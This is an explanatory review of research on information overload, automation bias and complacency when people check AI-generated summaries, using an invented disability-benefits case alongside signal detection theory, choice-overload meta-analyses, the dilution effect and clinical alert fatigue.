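# Information overload and automation complacency in AI-assisted decisions

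## What do information overload, automation bias and complacency mean?

Information overload occurs when a person has more information than they have the time or attention to deal with, and their decision suffers as a result. Automation bias is giving the output of a machine that helps with decisions more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Automation complacency is checking that output less than the machine's actual error rate and the stakes warrant. Management scholars wrote much of the early work on overload, while the research on automation developed from studies of cockpits and control rooms. Both apply when an AI system processes a large number of documents and gives a person its conclusions.

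In an invented case, a benefits officer has forty minutes to decide whether a man with a back injury qualifies for a disability payment. The file contains 180 pages of clinic letters, employer's forms and old assessments. An AI-generated two-page summary at the top of the screen recommends refusing the claim, on the ground that the man can walk 200 metres unaided. The officer refuses it, although a physiotherapist reports on page 131 that the man has been unable to walk that far unaided since an operation in March.

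The refusal is wrong, but the decision alone does not show why. The officer may have run out of time at page 90, or reached page 131 and missed the sentence that mattered because it looked like all the others. The officer may have read and understood the letter but assumed that the system had already taken it into account. Or the officer may never have opened the file, because the recommendations had been sound for months. The terms below are worth distinguishing because more time would help an officer who stopped at page 90, but not one who never opened the file.

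### Information overload

People complained of information overload long before the phrase existed. *Information overload in the information age* (Roetzel, 2018), a review of business research, quotes a thirteenth-century scholar's lament over "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". The phrase entered management writing in the early 1960s, and Bertram Gross used it in *The Managing of Organizations* (1964). Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* (1970) made it popular. According to KMWorld's *Bringing on the info overload*, Toffler took the idea from communications engineering. In this view, the brain sits at the end of a channel, and a channel with too many inputs delivers noise, like an overcrowded telephone wire.

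A year after Toffler, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the problem as a scarcity of attention. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from Simon's essay, including its best-known line, that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon drew an analogy with his neighbours' pair of rabbits, a male and a female. Lettuce runs short as rabbits multiply, and attention runs short as information multiplies, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on readers, and Simon suggested that friends include the hours they spent reading the *New York Times* when working out what it cost them. For the benefits office, the main cost of a 180-page file is the forty minutes an officer spends on it.

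No standard definition has emerged since. Roetzel proposes one that counts the material's complexity, redundancies and contradictions as part of the load, along with its amount. Under this definition, overload occurs when a scarce resource prevents the person from finding the best decision. That resource can be mental, because people can hold only so much in short-term memory and think about one thing at a time, or it can be the time or budget for the task. An auditor who reads every voucher and is swamped by them has reached a mental limit, while one who has too many vouchers to read them all is short of time or budget. The second auditor is in the same situation as the officer who stopped at page 90, and Roetzel notes that researchers have mostly neglected it.

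Under both Roetzel's definition and the shorter one above, information counts as overload only if it makes decisions worse. An officer who decides as well with a long file as with ten pages is not overloaded, even if she feels swamped. "Overload harms decisions" is therefore true by definition. Whether adding information makes decisions worse, and at what point, is an empirical question. The usual view is that decisions improve as information grows and then decline, following an inverted U, but this view needs support from experiments.

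### Contrast, sensitivity and criterion

An officer with a whole day free could still miss the physiotherapist's letter on page 131 because it has very little contrast. Contrast is how clearly the item that matters stands out from everything shown with it. The same letter would be hard to overlook in a three-page file, but here it is among forty letters on the same clinic's letterhead.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, gives a way to measure what low contrast does to a reader. It separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells signal from noise. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying yes, there is a signal here. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to the checking of AI output, as part of their design for a commercial test of AI skills.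 Suppose the AI's summary contains some false statements among the true ones, and the officer may correct any of them. Correcting a false statement is a hit; changing a true one is a false alarm. From the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $FA$ come sensitivity, written $d'$, and the criterion, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(FA)\right)$$

Here $z$ turns a rate into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, 16% about −1 and 2% about −2.

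Three imaginary officers show why both sensitivity and criterion matter. Anna corrects 84% of the false statements and wrongly changes 16% of the true ones, which gives her a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. Ben corrects only 50% of the false statements but wrongly changes just 2% of the true ones. His sensitivity is also 2, but his criterion is 1, so he can tell true from false as well as Anna can but wants stronger evidence before he changes a statement. Carla also corrects 50% of the false statements, but she wrongly changes 16% of the true ones, and her sensitivity is only 1. Ben and Carla miss the same share of errors for different reasons. Carla has trouble seeing errors, so a layout that made them stand out would help her, while Ben needs a reason to act on errors he already half suspects.

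Low contrast in what is on the screen shows up in such data as low sensitivity, but sensitivity also depends on the reader. A former nurse, for example, might pick out the physiotherapist's sentence at once.

The right criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Peh and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the odds that a statement is true by the stakes of wrongly changing a true statement, then dividing by the stakes of letting a false one through. If one statement in twenty is false, the odds are 19 to 1. An officer who minds both mistakes equally should then correct a statement only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true. If letting an error through matters 19 times as much, the criterion falls to 1, and any evidence that favours "false" over "true" is enough. So an officer who lets most of a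 reliable system's statements pass may be right to do so.

(A warning about words. Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient. They mean lenient towards the AI's output. Measured as above, by the evidence a person wants before calling something an error, the over-reliant person's criterion is too high.)

### Automation bias and automation complacency

The psychologist Linda Skitka worked with Kathleen Mosier for four years on what their group called automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on that work to NASA's Ames Research Center, divides the resulting mistakes into commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. The refusal of the disability claim is a commission error if the officer refused it because of the recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.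 Suppose the benefits system also marks urgent cases but leaves this one unmarked, although a letter in the file mentions an eviction date. The officer makes an omission error if they overlook the eviction because the case was unmarked.

People also overlook things when no machine is involved, so a missed eviction date by itself is weak evidence that automation caused the error. To isolate the effect of automation, Skitka gave one group of students a monitoring aid that failed to announce a few events, and showed another group the same events with no aid. Only extra misses in the group with the aid would be evidence that the automation was at fault.

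When an officer makes a commission error, they may never have looked at the other evidence, or they may have looked and discounted it in favour of the machine. To tell these apart, Skitka's group designed scenarios that made the machine's output and the other evidence equally visible. Philosophers still debate what automation bias is. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) name both a "cognitive heuristic account" and an "overtrust account". Roughly, an officer might use the recommendation as a mental shortcut, or might believe the system to be better than it is. The definition used here concerns how much weight the machine's output gets, whatever the cause.

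Complacency concerns whether a person looks at the evidence, not how they weigh it. An officer who stops opening files is complacent even when every recommendation is right, though nobody will notice until one is wrong. In practice, complacency overlaps with automation bias, because evidence the officer never sees gets no weight. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observed that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and proposed a single model of both, centred on attention.

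The definition of complacency also has to include the real error rate and the stakes. If audits had found one bad recommendation in five thousand, and a mistake delayed the claimant by a few days, an officer who skimmed would be using scarce attention well. Evidence that people check a machine less over time is therefore not enough to show complacency. An observer also needs a benchmark for how much checking would have been right, and that benchmark depends on an error rate the office may not know.

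### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Trust is an attitude about how reliable a source is, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the source says. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, stresses the distinction because the two can differ. An officer may rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with the officer's own views. Another may distrust the system but follow it anyway because thirty more claims are waiting. In both cases, a questionnaire about trust would give a misleading picture of what happens to the claims.

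Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Most researchers observe them with a judge-advisor experiment, in which the person is the judge and the AI is the advisor. The participant studies a case and gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer and can mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis set out how different schools of research label these patterns. The traditional approach looks only at the advice and the final answer. The appropriateness view, an alternative that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, also considers the first answer.

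| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional label | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
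| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |

The approaches differ most in the top row. A participant who was wrong before seeing any advice and stayed wrong counts as over-reliant in the traditional approach, although the advice may have changed nothing. The appropriateness view excludes all cases where the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. It measures how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

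Under either approach, over-reliance can appear only where the AI is wrong, and under-reliance only where it is right. Suppose Dev and Ellen each decide whether to grant or refuse the same twenty claims, and the AI's recommendations are sound on sixteen and bad on four. Dev accepts all twenty. Ellen accepts fourteen of the sound recommendations and two of the bad ones. Both make sixteen correct decisions, or 80%, even though Dev accepted all of the bad advice and Ellen accepted half of it and rejected an eighth of the good advice. Counting only the sixteen sound recommendations would give Dev a perfect record. Rates of agreement with the AI don't reveal over-reliance or under-reliance either, because they combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

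Over-reliance can be observed only when the system's advice is wrong, so experimenters often plant wrong advice. Ordinary office records are a poor source of evidence because they contain few such cases. If a system errs on one claim in fifty, a review of a hundred decisions will include about two in which someone could have accepted a bad recommendation. Researchers also need to measure how often people reject correct advice, since an officer who rejected every recommendation would never over-rely but would lose all the benefit of the system.

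The judge-advisor experiment, the standard way to measure over-reliance, may also reduce it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The benefits officer, by contrast, sees the recommendation from the start.

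### How overload and reliance may feed each other

An officer with forty minutes to read 180 pages has an obvious motive to rely on a two-page AI summary. Information overload may therefore lead people to rely on AI more than its accuracy justifies. An increase in agreement with the AI would not confirm this hypothesis, because relying more on good advice is beneficial. A better test would vary how much information people face and count how often they accept wrong advice.

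The machine may also add to the overload. Simon's test, quoted by Conversable Economist, is that a computer or a new department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it produces. The benefits system, which turns 180 pages into two, passes this test only if the officer stops reading the file. An officer who checks the summary against the file has 182 pages to read and compare, plus any explanations and warnings the system attaches. The system therefore saves attention largely because the officer checks less, and how much checking the officer can safely give up depends on how often the system is wrong.

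## Does more information make decisions worse?

The idea that decisions improve with information and then get worse goes back to a 1965 war game. The psychologists Siegfried Streufert and Harold Schroder asked groups to plan the invasion of an island and gave some groups much more information than others. They counted "integrations," their term for decisions that build on one another. As information increased, the count rose, peaked and then fell. With Michael Driver, they made this inverted U part of a general theory in *Human Information Processing* (1967), which became the usual starting point for research on overload.

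Streufert and Schroder also tested how abstractly people thought and put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups. The abstract thinkers made more integrations, but both kinds of group peaked at the same amount of information. If that were true in general, the benefits office could look for one best file length and use it for every officer.

But a count of integrations doesn't measure whether decisions are good, because decisions can fit together in a plan that loses the battle. The accounting researcher Errol Iselin argued in 1996 that the shape of the curve for decision quality depends on whether the extra information is relevant. Relevant facts reduce uncertainty, each usually by less than the one before. They also take effort to combine, and past the limit of what a person can handle, another fact does more harm than good. Decision quality therefore rises and then falls, forming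 an inverted U. Irrelevant facts only take effort, so they should make decisions worse from the first one.

Later experiments varied how fast information reached groups and measured the quality of their decisions, with conflicting results. In some experiments quality fell at high loads, in others accuracy kept rising, and in a few the groups' output rose and then levelled off.

### Experiments with a right answer

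In the best-known early test of information overload in individuals, *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) varied the number of brands offered to shoppers and the number of facts about each brand. They tested three levels of each, for nine combinations, and calculated total load by multiplying the number of brands by the number of facts per brand. A choice counted as correct if the shopper picked the brand closest to the ideal they had described. People who received more information felt more satisfied but chose worse. In a follow-up under the same title, Jacoby (1974) tested 192 housewives, and the results tended to confirm that there was a limit to how much information they could use.

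Critics soon found a problem with the scoring. A shopper who picks at random will be right 25% of the time with four brands but only 8% of the time with twelve, so scores should fall as brands are added even if nobody is overloaded. Suppose shoppers find the right brand 60% of the time among four and 45% of the time among twelve. Their score drops by 15 points, but they beat guessing by 35 points with four brands and by 37 with twelve. J. Edward Russo argued against the original conclusion in a reply, *More Information Is Better* (1974). Reanalyses of the early data and most later consumer research also indicated that shoppers generally made better choices with more information.

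Some later experiments suggest why. Grether and Wilde (1984), in *Consumer choice and information*, found that people were good at screening out irrelevant information. The quality of their choices depended on how many attributes mattered to them, not simply on how many the experimenters showed. Grether and Wilde saw only weak signs of overload, and only when many attributes mattered and people had information on all of them. This counts against Iselin's prediction that irrelevant facts do harm from the start, at least where people can recognise at a glance what is irrelevant, which they can't do with the forty similar letters in the benefits file.

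Jacoby's own view also shifted. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that by 1984 Jacoby had concluded that in most real situations people stop far short of overloading themselves. But NYU Stern's *Prof. Jacob Jacoby on consumer choices* reproduces a news item, based on a 2004 magazine article, in which Jacoby repeats the original finding, using beer and cereal as examples. The two positions are compatible, because people may choose badly when an experimenter gives them a mass of information but avoid the problem in a shop by not reading most of the labels. An officer with a duty to consider the whole file is more like the people in the experiment.

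Bankruptcy prediction gives a cleaner test because the experimenter knows which firms failed. Participants look at financial figures from real companies and say which ones went bankrupt. Hwang and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, pooled 31 such experiments from 18 studies. They distinguished between making information more diverse, such as by adding profit to a table of sales figures, and making it more repetitive, such as by adding another year of sales. They found that both could make predictions less accurate.

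The harm from repetition is the more surprising result, since another year of the same figure doesn't require the reader to learn anything new. However, individual experiments on redundant information have produced conflicting results. Ahmed Belkaoui found in 1984 that redundant financial ratios made predictions more accurate, but Rakoto added whole financial statements in a 2005 experiment and found that accuracy fell.

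Other accounting experiments have also had mixed results. In 1980 Cornelius Casey gave loan officers either a set of ratios, the ratios with a balance sheet and income statement, or all of these with the explanatory notes. The balance sheet and income statement made their predictions more accurate, while adding the notes neither improved nor reduced accuracy. Overall, results in the field lean towards lower accuracy at high information loads, though several experiments found no decline. Splitting a total into its components also adds numbers to the page, but it has made little difference to accuracy.

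Studies more consistently find that people use a smaller share of the information as the amount grows, and are poor at noticing this. Eugene Chewning and Adrian Harrell (1990) used statistics to work out which figures influenced each person's judgments. Some participants used fewer figures when given eight than when given six, and were unaware of the change. In a 1998 experiment by Stocks and Tuttle, people with more figures believed they were combining more of them, although the share they used had fallen. Feeling overloaded isn't a dependable warning either. Hirsch and Volnhals (2012) found that the feeling grew as people went from too little information to the best amount, but didn't grow significantly between the best amount and too much. An officer may therefore feel no more overloaded than usual after extra pages have stopped helping.

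These experiments used six or eight figures at a time, or a few pages of accounts. They are good evidence that overload can happen in a task with a right answer, but they give little indication of where the peak would be for a 180-page file that is mostly text and that the reader can skip parts of.

### Too many jams

The most famous evidence that more options can be worse comes from a grocery shop, where Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set out either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a tasting table and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for one dollar off. According to Collins's blog post *Not the jam study again*, 60% of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. Of those who stopped, 3% bought jam after seeing 24 kinds and 30% after seeing 6.

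Of every hundred people who walked past, 40 stopped at the display of six jams and 12 bought jam, while 60 stopped at the display of 24 and about two bought jam. The larger display might have attracted more idle browsers who were never going to buy, but that can't fully explain why fewer of the people walking past bought jam.

Iyengar and Lepper ran a similar test with chocolates in a laboratory. People who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from six, but found it harder and more frustrating. They then rated the chocolate they had picked lower, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 6.3. At the end, 12% of them took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48% of those who chose from six.

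Researchers call this effect choice overload, in which more options make people less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they choose. Unlike the answers in the bankruptcy experiments, a choice of jam can't be marked wrong, so experimenters measure purchases and satisfaction. These measures are only indirect evidence about whether people judge well.

The overload effect has been hard to repeat. Benjamin Scheibehenne ran the jam study again in an upmarket German supermarket, with 504 people instead of the original 249, and found no sign of it. Rainer Greifeneder found no effect with exotic chocolates in a laboratory, and Scheibehenne found none with jelly beans. Some shops sold more after cutting their range, but in many cases sales fell or stayed the same.

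Scheibehenne and colleagues then gathered every experiment they could find, published or not, which came to 50 experiments with 63 conditions and 5,036 participants. They put the results on a common scale, $d$, which is the difference between the small-selection and large-selection groups divided by the standard deviation. A positive $d$ means overload, and a negative one means people did better with more options. The jam study had a $d$ of 0.77 and the chocolate study 0.88, both large. The average of all 63 conditions was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Journal articles reported more overload than unpublished manuscripts, and older experiments more than newer ones, which suggests that journals had favoured the striking early results.

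### How an average of zero can hide real effects

It would be easy to read 0.02 as proof that the number of options makes no difference. But the confidence interval describes the average across all settings, and a new setting may be far from the average. The statistical model that Scheibehenne and colleagues used treats the result of experiment $i$ as a sum of three parts:

$$d_i = D + u_i + e_i$$

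$D$ is the average effect, $u_i$ is how far the true effect in setting $i$ departs from that average, and $e_i$ is chance error from testing a limited number of people. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of $u_i$ at 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If true effects follow a normal curve with that spread, roughly three settings in ten have overload of at least 0.2 and about a quarter have a benefit from more options of at least 0.2, and these opposite effects cancel out in the average.

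That calculation depends heavily on a few experiments. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero, but the share of the variation that chance couldn't explain fell from 68% to 22%. So the effect may be close to zero in most settings and large in a handful.

More persuasive evidence comes from experiments that changed only one condition. Scheibehenne and colleagues report effect sizes for several such comparisons.

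| Choice | Set sizes | Condition | $d$ | Changed condition | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils | 6 or 30 | one attribute each | −0.12 | six attributes each | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 or 30 | four attributes each | −0.28 | nine attributes each | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | 4 or 16 | clear ideal in mind | −0.36 | no clear ideal | 0.72 |
| Coffee | 5 or 50 | familiar with coffee | 0.09 | unfamiliar | 0.64 |
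| Chocolates | 6 or 30 | no time pressure | 0.08 | time pressure | 1.21 |

The rows for pencils and MP3 players are the most relevant to information overload. Thirty pencils with one attribute each give a shopper 30 facts to consider, while thirty with six attributes each give 180. A large selection of pencils caused problems only when there was also a lot to read about each one. The samples were small, with only 21 people per condition for the time-pressure result, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. Still, two groups of researchers found overload only under time pressure, and the benefits officer works under time pressure. In an experiment on choosing a charity, a large selection put people off when they knew they would have to justify their choice, as officials usually must.

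Alexander Chernev and colleagues made such conditions the centre of their own meta-analysis, *Choice overload* (2014). They sorted them into four types, which Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, describe with examples:

- how complex the set is, for instance whether one option is clearly the best;
- how difficult the task is, for instance whether there is a time limit;
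- how unsure people are of their own preferences;
- whether they want to buy something or are only browsing.

Chernev and colleagues found good evidence of overload when they took these conditions into account. That doesn't contradict the 2010 result, because the average effect across all settings can be zero while the effect is positive for hurried people who don't know what they like.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the list of conditions linked to overload. Those who build an experiment around a condition choose one they expect to work, and journals are more likely to publish the successes. Scheibehenne and colleagues also point out that no condition on the list is enough to produce overload alone. For example, mixing up the options instead of sorting them into categories seems to matter in some experiments, but most of the experiments that found no overload hadn't sorted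 their options either.

Zhang and Xu offer an explanation that brings back the inverted U. Perhaps satisfaction does rise and then fall with the number of options, but the peak comes at a different number for different people and products. An invented score shows what this would do to an experiment. Let satisfaction with $x$ options be

$$S(x) = 7 - \left(\frac{x-p}{10}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the number of options at which a person is happiest. For novices $p$ is 8, and for connoisseurs it is 22. An experimenter compares 6 jams with 24. The novices' satisfaction falls from 6.96 to 4.44, and the connoisseurs' rises from 4.44 to 6.96. If half the customers are novices, the average is 5.70 at both tables. The experimenter reports that the number of jams made no difference, although it made a large difference to everyone who took part.

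To test the idea, Zhang and Xu looked at how much results vary between experiments. If the peak moves, results should vary most among experiments with set sizes near it, because going from the smaller set to the larger one will raise satisfaction for some people and lower it for others. If conditions make the curve steeper or flatter without moving the peak, results should vary most far from the peak. If satisfaction only rises with more options, or only falls, the variation shouldn't have a hump in the middle. Zhang and Xu proved this last point for a broad family of curves and checked it with simulations.

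They then applied the test to the articles that Chernev and colleagues had collected, leaving out three with unsuitable measures, and found the hump. The effects had a standard deviation of about 0.25 when the two set sizes in an experiment averaged 5, between about 1 and 1.7 at averages of 10 to 12, and about 0.5 at 16 to 19. The hump remained when they dropped studies one at a time. This evidence is clever but indirect, and it comes from 18 articles, so each point on the curve is based on only a few results. Journals' bias towards striking results could also have distorted the pattern.

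If the amount of information at which performance peaks varies, that would explain why the single curve Scheibehenne and colleagues fitted to all 63 conditions accounted for only 2% of the variation. It would also mean that the two groups in the 1965 war game, which peaked at the same point, were a poor guide to people in general. If experienced officers can use more of a file than new ones, no single page limit will suit both.

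Few experimenters have tested more than two set sizes at once. In 2017 Moser and colleagues had 611 people choose from an online shop with 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates. Average satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50 chocolates, which looks like an inverted U, but the differences were indistinguishable from chance in ordinary statistical tests. Zhang and Xu reused these data by splitting the participants at random into many small simulated studies.

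### More confidence without more accuracy

Extra information can also do harm by making people overconfident. In *Additional information*, Collins describes an experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic ran with racing handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. The handicappers first made predictions from five facts of their choice about each horse. They then received five more facts, then ten more, then twenty more, and could revise their predictions each time.

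The handicappers picked the winner in 17% of races whether they had five, ten or forty facts. Guessing would have given 10%, since each race had ten horses. With five facts they expected to be right 19% of the time, which was close to their actual accuracy, but they expected 24% with ten facts and more than 30% with forty. The first five facts contained nearly everything they could use, so the other 35 made them more confident without making them more accurate.

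In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students a psychiatric case history in four instalments and asked them multiple-choice questions about the patient after each. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy never reached 30%. Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie (2008) found in three studies, including one on college football results, that confidence grew more than accuracy as people received more information. In a 1994 experiment by Davis and colleagues on forecasting company earnings, both redundant and new information raised people's confidence, while their forecasts became substantially less accurate.

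The finding has held up with several kinds of task and expert, but not in every study. In most of the accounting experiments that recorded confidence, extra figures left it unchanged. One difference may be that Slovic's handicappers and Oskamp's clinicians received the evidence on a single case in stages and could feel that they knew more each time, while someone given a thick file all at once has no thinner version to compare it with. A later section discusses whether a long answer from an AI system raises confidence in the same way.

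This matters for the benefits officer because confidence affects when people stop looking. An officer who has read 90 pages may feel well informed and decide without reaching page 131, even if the last 80 pages they read added nothing to the first ten.

### The dilution effect

An officer can also find the crucial letter, understand it and still give it too little weight because of everything else in the file. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley (1981) named this the dilution effect. They asked people to make predictions about strangers from short descriptions. Some descriptions contained only relevant facts, while others also included irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts made people's predictions less extreme, as if they had given the relevant facts less weight.

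In probability theory, an irrelevant fact should change nothing. The rule for updating on a new fact is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fact if the claim is true})}{P(\text{fact if the claim is false})}$$

A man is just as likely to have two sisters whether or not he can walk 200 metres, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. People seem to do something closer to averaging. Suppose an officer would rate the claimant's disability at 9 out of 10 based on the physiotherapist's letter alone, and at 5 based on any one of three neutral facts about his family and hobbies. Averaging the four ratings gives 6, which makes a strong claim look borderline.

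Unlike low contrast, dilution affects a letter the officer has already noticed, so a clearer layout wouldn't solve it. Removing the irrelevant material would help, and so would deciding how much the letter counts before reading on.

Later researchers have found dilution in many settings, mostly by testing new variations instead of closely repeating the 1981 studies. In drug advertising, for example, Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar (2017) found that people judged a drug's side effects to be less serious overall when the advertisement listed minor ones, such as a dry mouth, along with the grave ones. A complete list of warnings can therefore leave people less worried than a short one. However, Ellen Peters and Myron Rothbart (2000) showed that irrelevant details could weaken a prediction about a person, leave it unchanged or even strengthen it, depending on how typical of a group the details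 made that person seem.

Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger (1989) tested whether people make better predictions when they have to justify them. Participants predicted students' grades from the number of hours each student studied per week, with or without irrelevant details about the student's life. The irrelevant details diluted the influence of study hours more among participants who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they were trying harder to use all the information they had.

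That habit is sensible in ordinary conversation, because people usually mention things for a reason. Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Boettger (1996) tested whether it caused the effect by telling some participants that nobody had screened the facts for relevance. Among those participants, having to justify a prediction eliminated the dilution. Nobody screened the 180 pages in the benefits file either, since most were included because a clinic or an employer sent them. An officer who is told this may find it easier to set the irrelevant pages aside.

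## When everything is flagged, do people stop noticing what matters?

A single yellow flag in 180 pages would make the physiotherapist's letter on page 131 stand out. But software that flags one sentence usually flags others, and with sixty flags the officer has to sort through flags instead of pages. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they become more numerous, more repetitive or more often false. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, where prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions or patients' allergies.

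### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports average override rates between 46% and 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which doctors overrode 87% of alerts even in the highest severity class.

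These figures don't show that doctors have stopped noticing alerts, because an override can be the right decision. Across the 23 studies, expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Doctors may also override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have picked whichever reason was quickest to click, but others probably did what the alert advised. Doctors at another hospital had certainly noticed the alerts they overrode, because they had to talk to a pharmacist to get a password first. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that they still overrode 65%.

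Some overrides are dangerous, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. To find out whether alerts have worn doctors down, researchers need to know what makes doctors respond to them less often.

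### Too many, too false or too familiar

Doctors might ignore alerts because there are too many to read in the time available, or because they have learned that most are false. They might also have seen the same message so often that they no longer notice it. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, a 2016 paper by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, discusses this last process, called habituation, in computer-security warnings. People often call all three "alert fatigue", but the remedies differ. A hospital could send fewer alerts, make them more accurate, or change how they look.

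Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts, so the reminder data are more informative.

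Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The share was 30% lower for each additional reminder, which would take an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. If this relationship is causal and holds at every level, the number accepted per visit is proportional to $n \times 0.7^n$ for $n$ reminders received. This expression equals 0.70 for one reminder, 0.98 for two, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. Beyond three, adding a reminder would reduce the total number accepted, and the median in the study was 3.2. This is an inverted U like those in the research on information overload, but it rests on a comparison between clinicians, not an experiment. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have had sicker patients and harder visits, and the researchers could adjust for that only roughly.

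About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference to acceptance, so the problem wasn't simply a heavy workload.

That may not be habituation, because Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A doctor who has already decided against a test for a patient learns nothing from a second reminder about it. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. This gap would be expected if many of those who first said no had a lasting reason.

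Ancker and colleagues tested habituation more directly by following six newly introduced reminders. If familiarity dulls the response, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. Only the reminder for flu vaccinations in people over 65 showed that pattern, and by late in the season many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and an earlier study by Peter Embi and Anthony Leonard (2012) suggests that it does occur. In that study, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

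The evidence on whether the number of alerts matters is also mixed. In a randomised trial of public health messages, Janet Baseman and colleagues (2013) found that each extra message per week cut people's odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. But an influential 2006 review of prescribing alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

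Clinicians often blame false alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 and positive effects in 14. Several studies linked frequent false alarms to a weaker response, and staff in some hospitals deliberately switched alarms off.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

An alarm that misses fewer dangers can prevent less harm. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a hospital can choose between two alarms.

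| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions caught, of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 safe prescriptions | 990 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 41% |
| Share of alerts that staff heed (assumed) | 10% | 80% |
| Harms averted | 9 | 56 |

The strict alarm misses 30 dangerous prescriptions instead of 10, but it prevents six times as much harm because staff act on it. In signal detection theory terms, the two alarms have similar sensitivity, about 2.9 for the strict one and 2.6 for the other. They differ mainly in their criterion, since the strict alarm requires more evidence before it sounds.

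The result depends on how often staff heed each alarm, and those rates are invented. Staff would have to heed 62% of the sensitive alarm's alerts for it to avert as many harms as the strict one. A less arbitrary assumption is probability matching, people's tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it proves right. Staff would then heed 8% of the sensitive alarm's alerts and 41% of the strict alarm's, and the strict alarm would still avert more harms, about 29 compared with 7.

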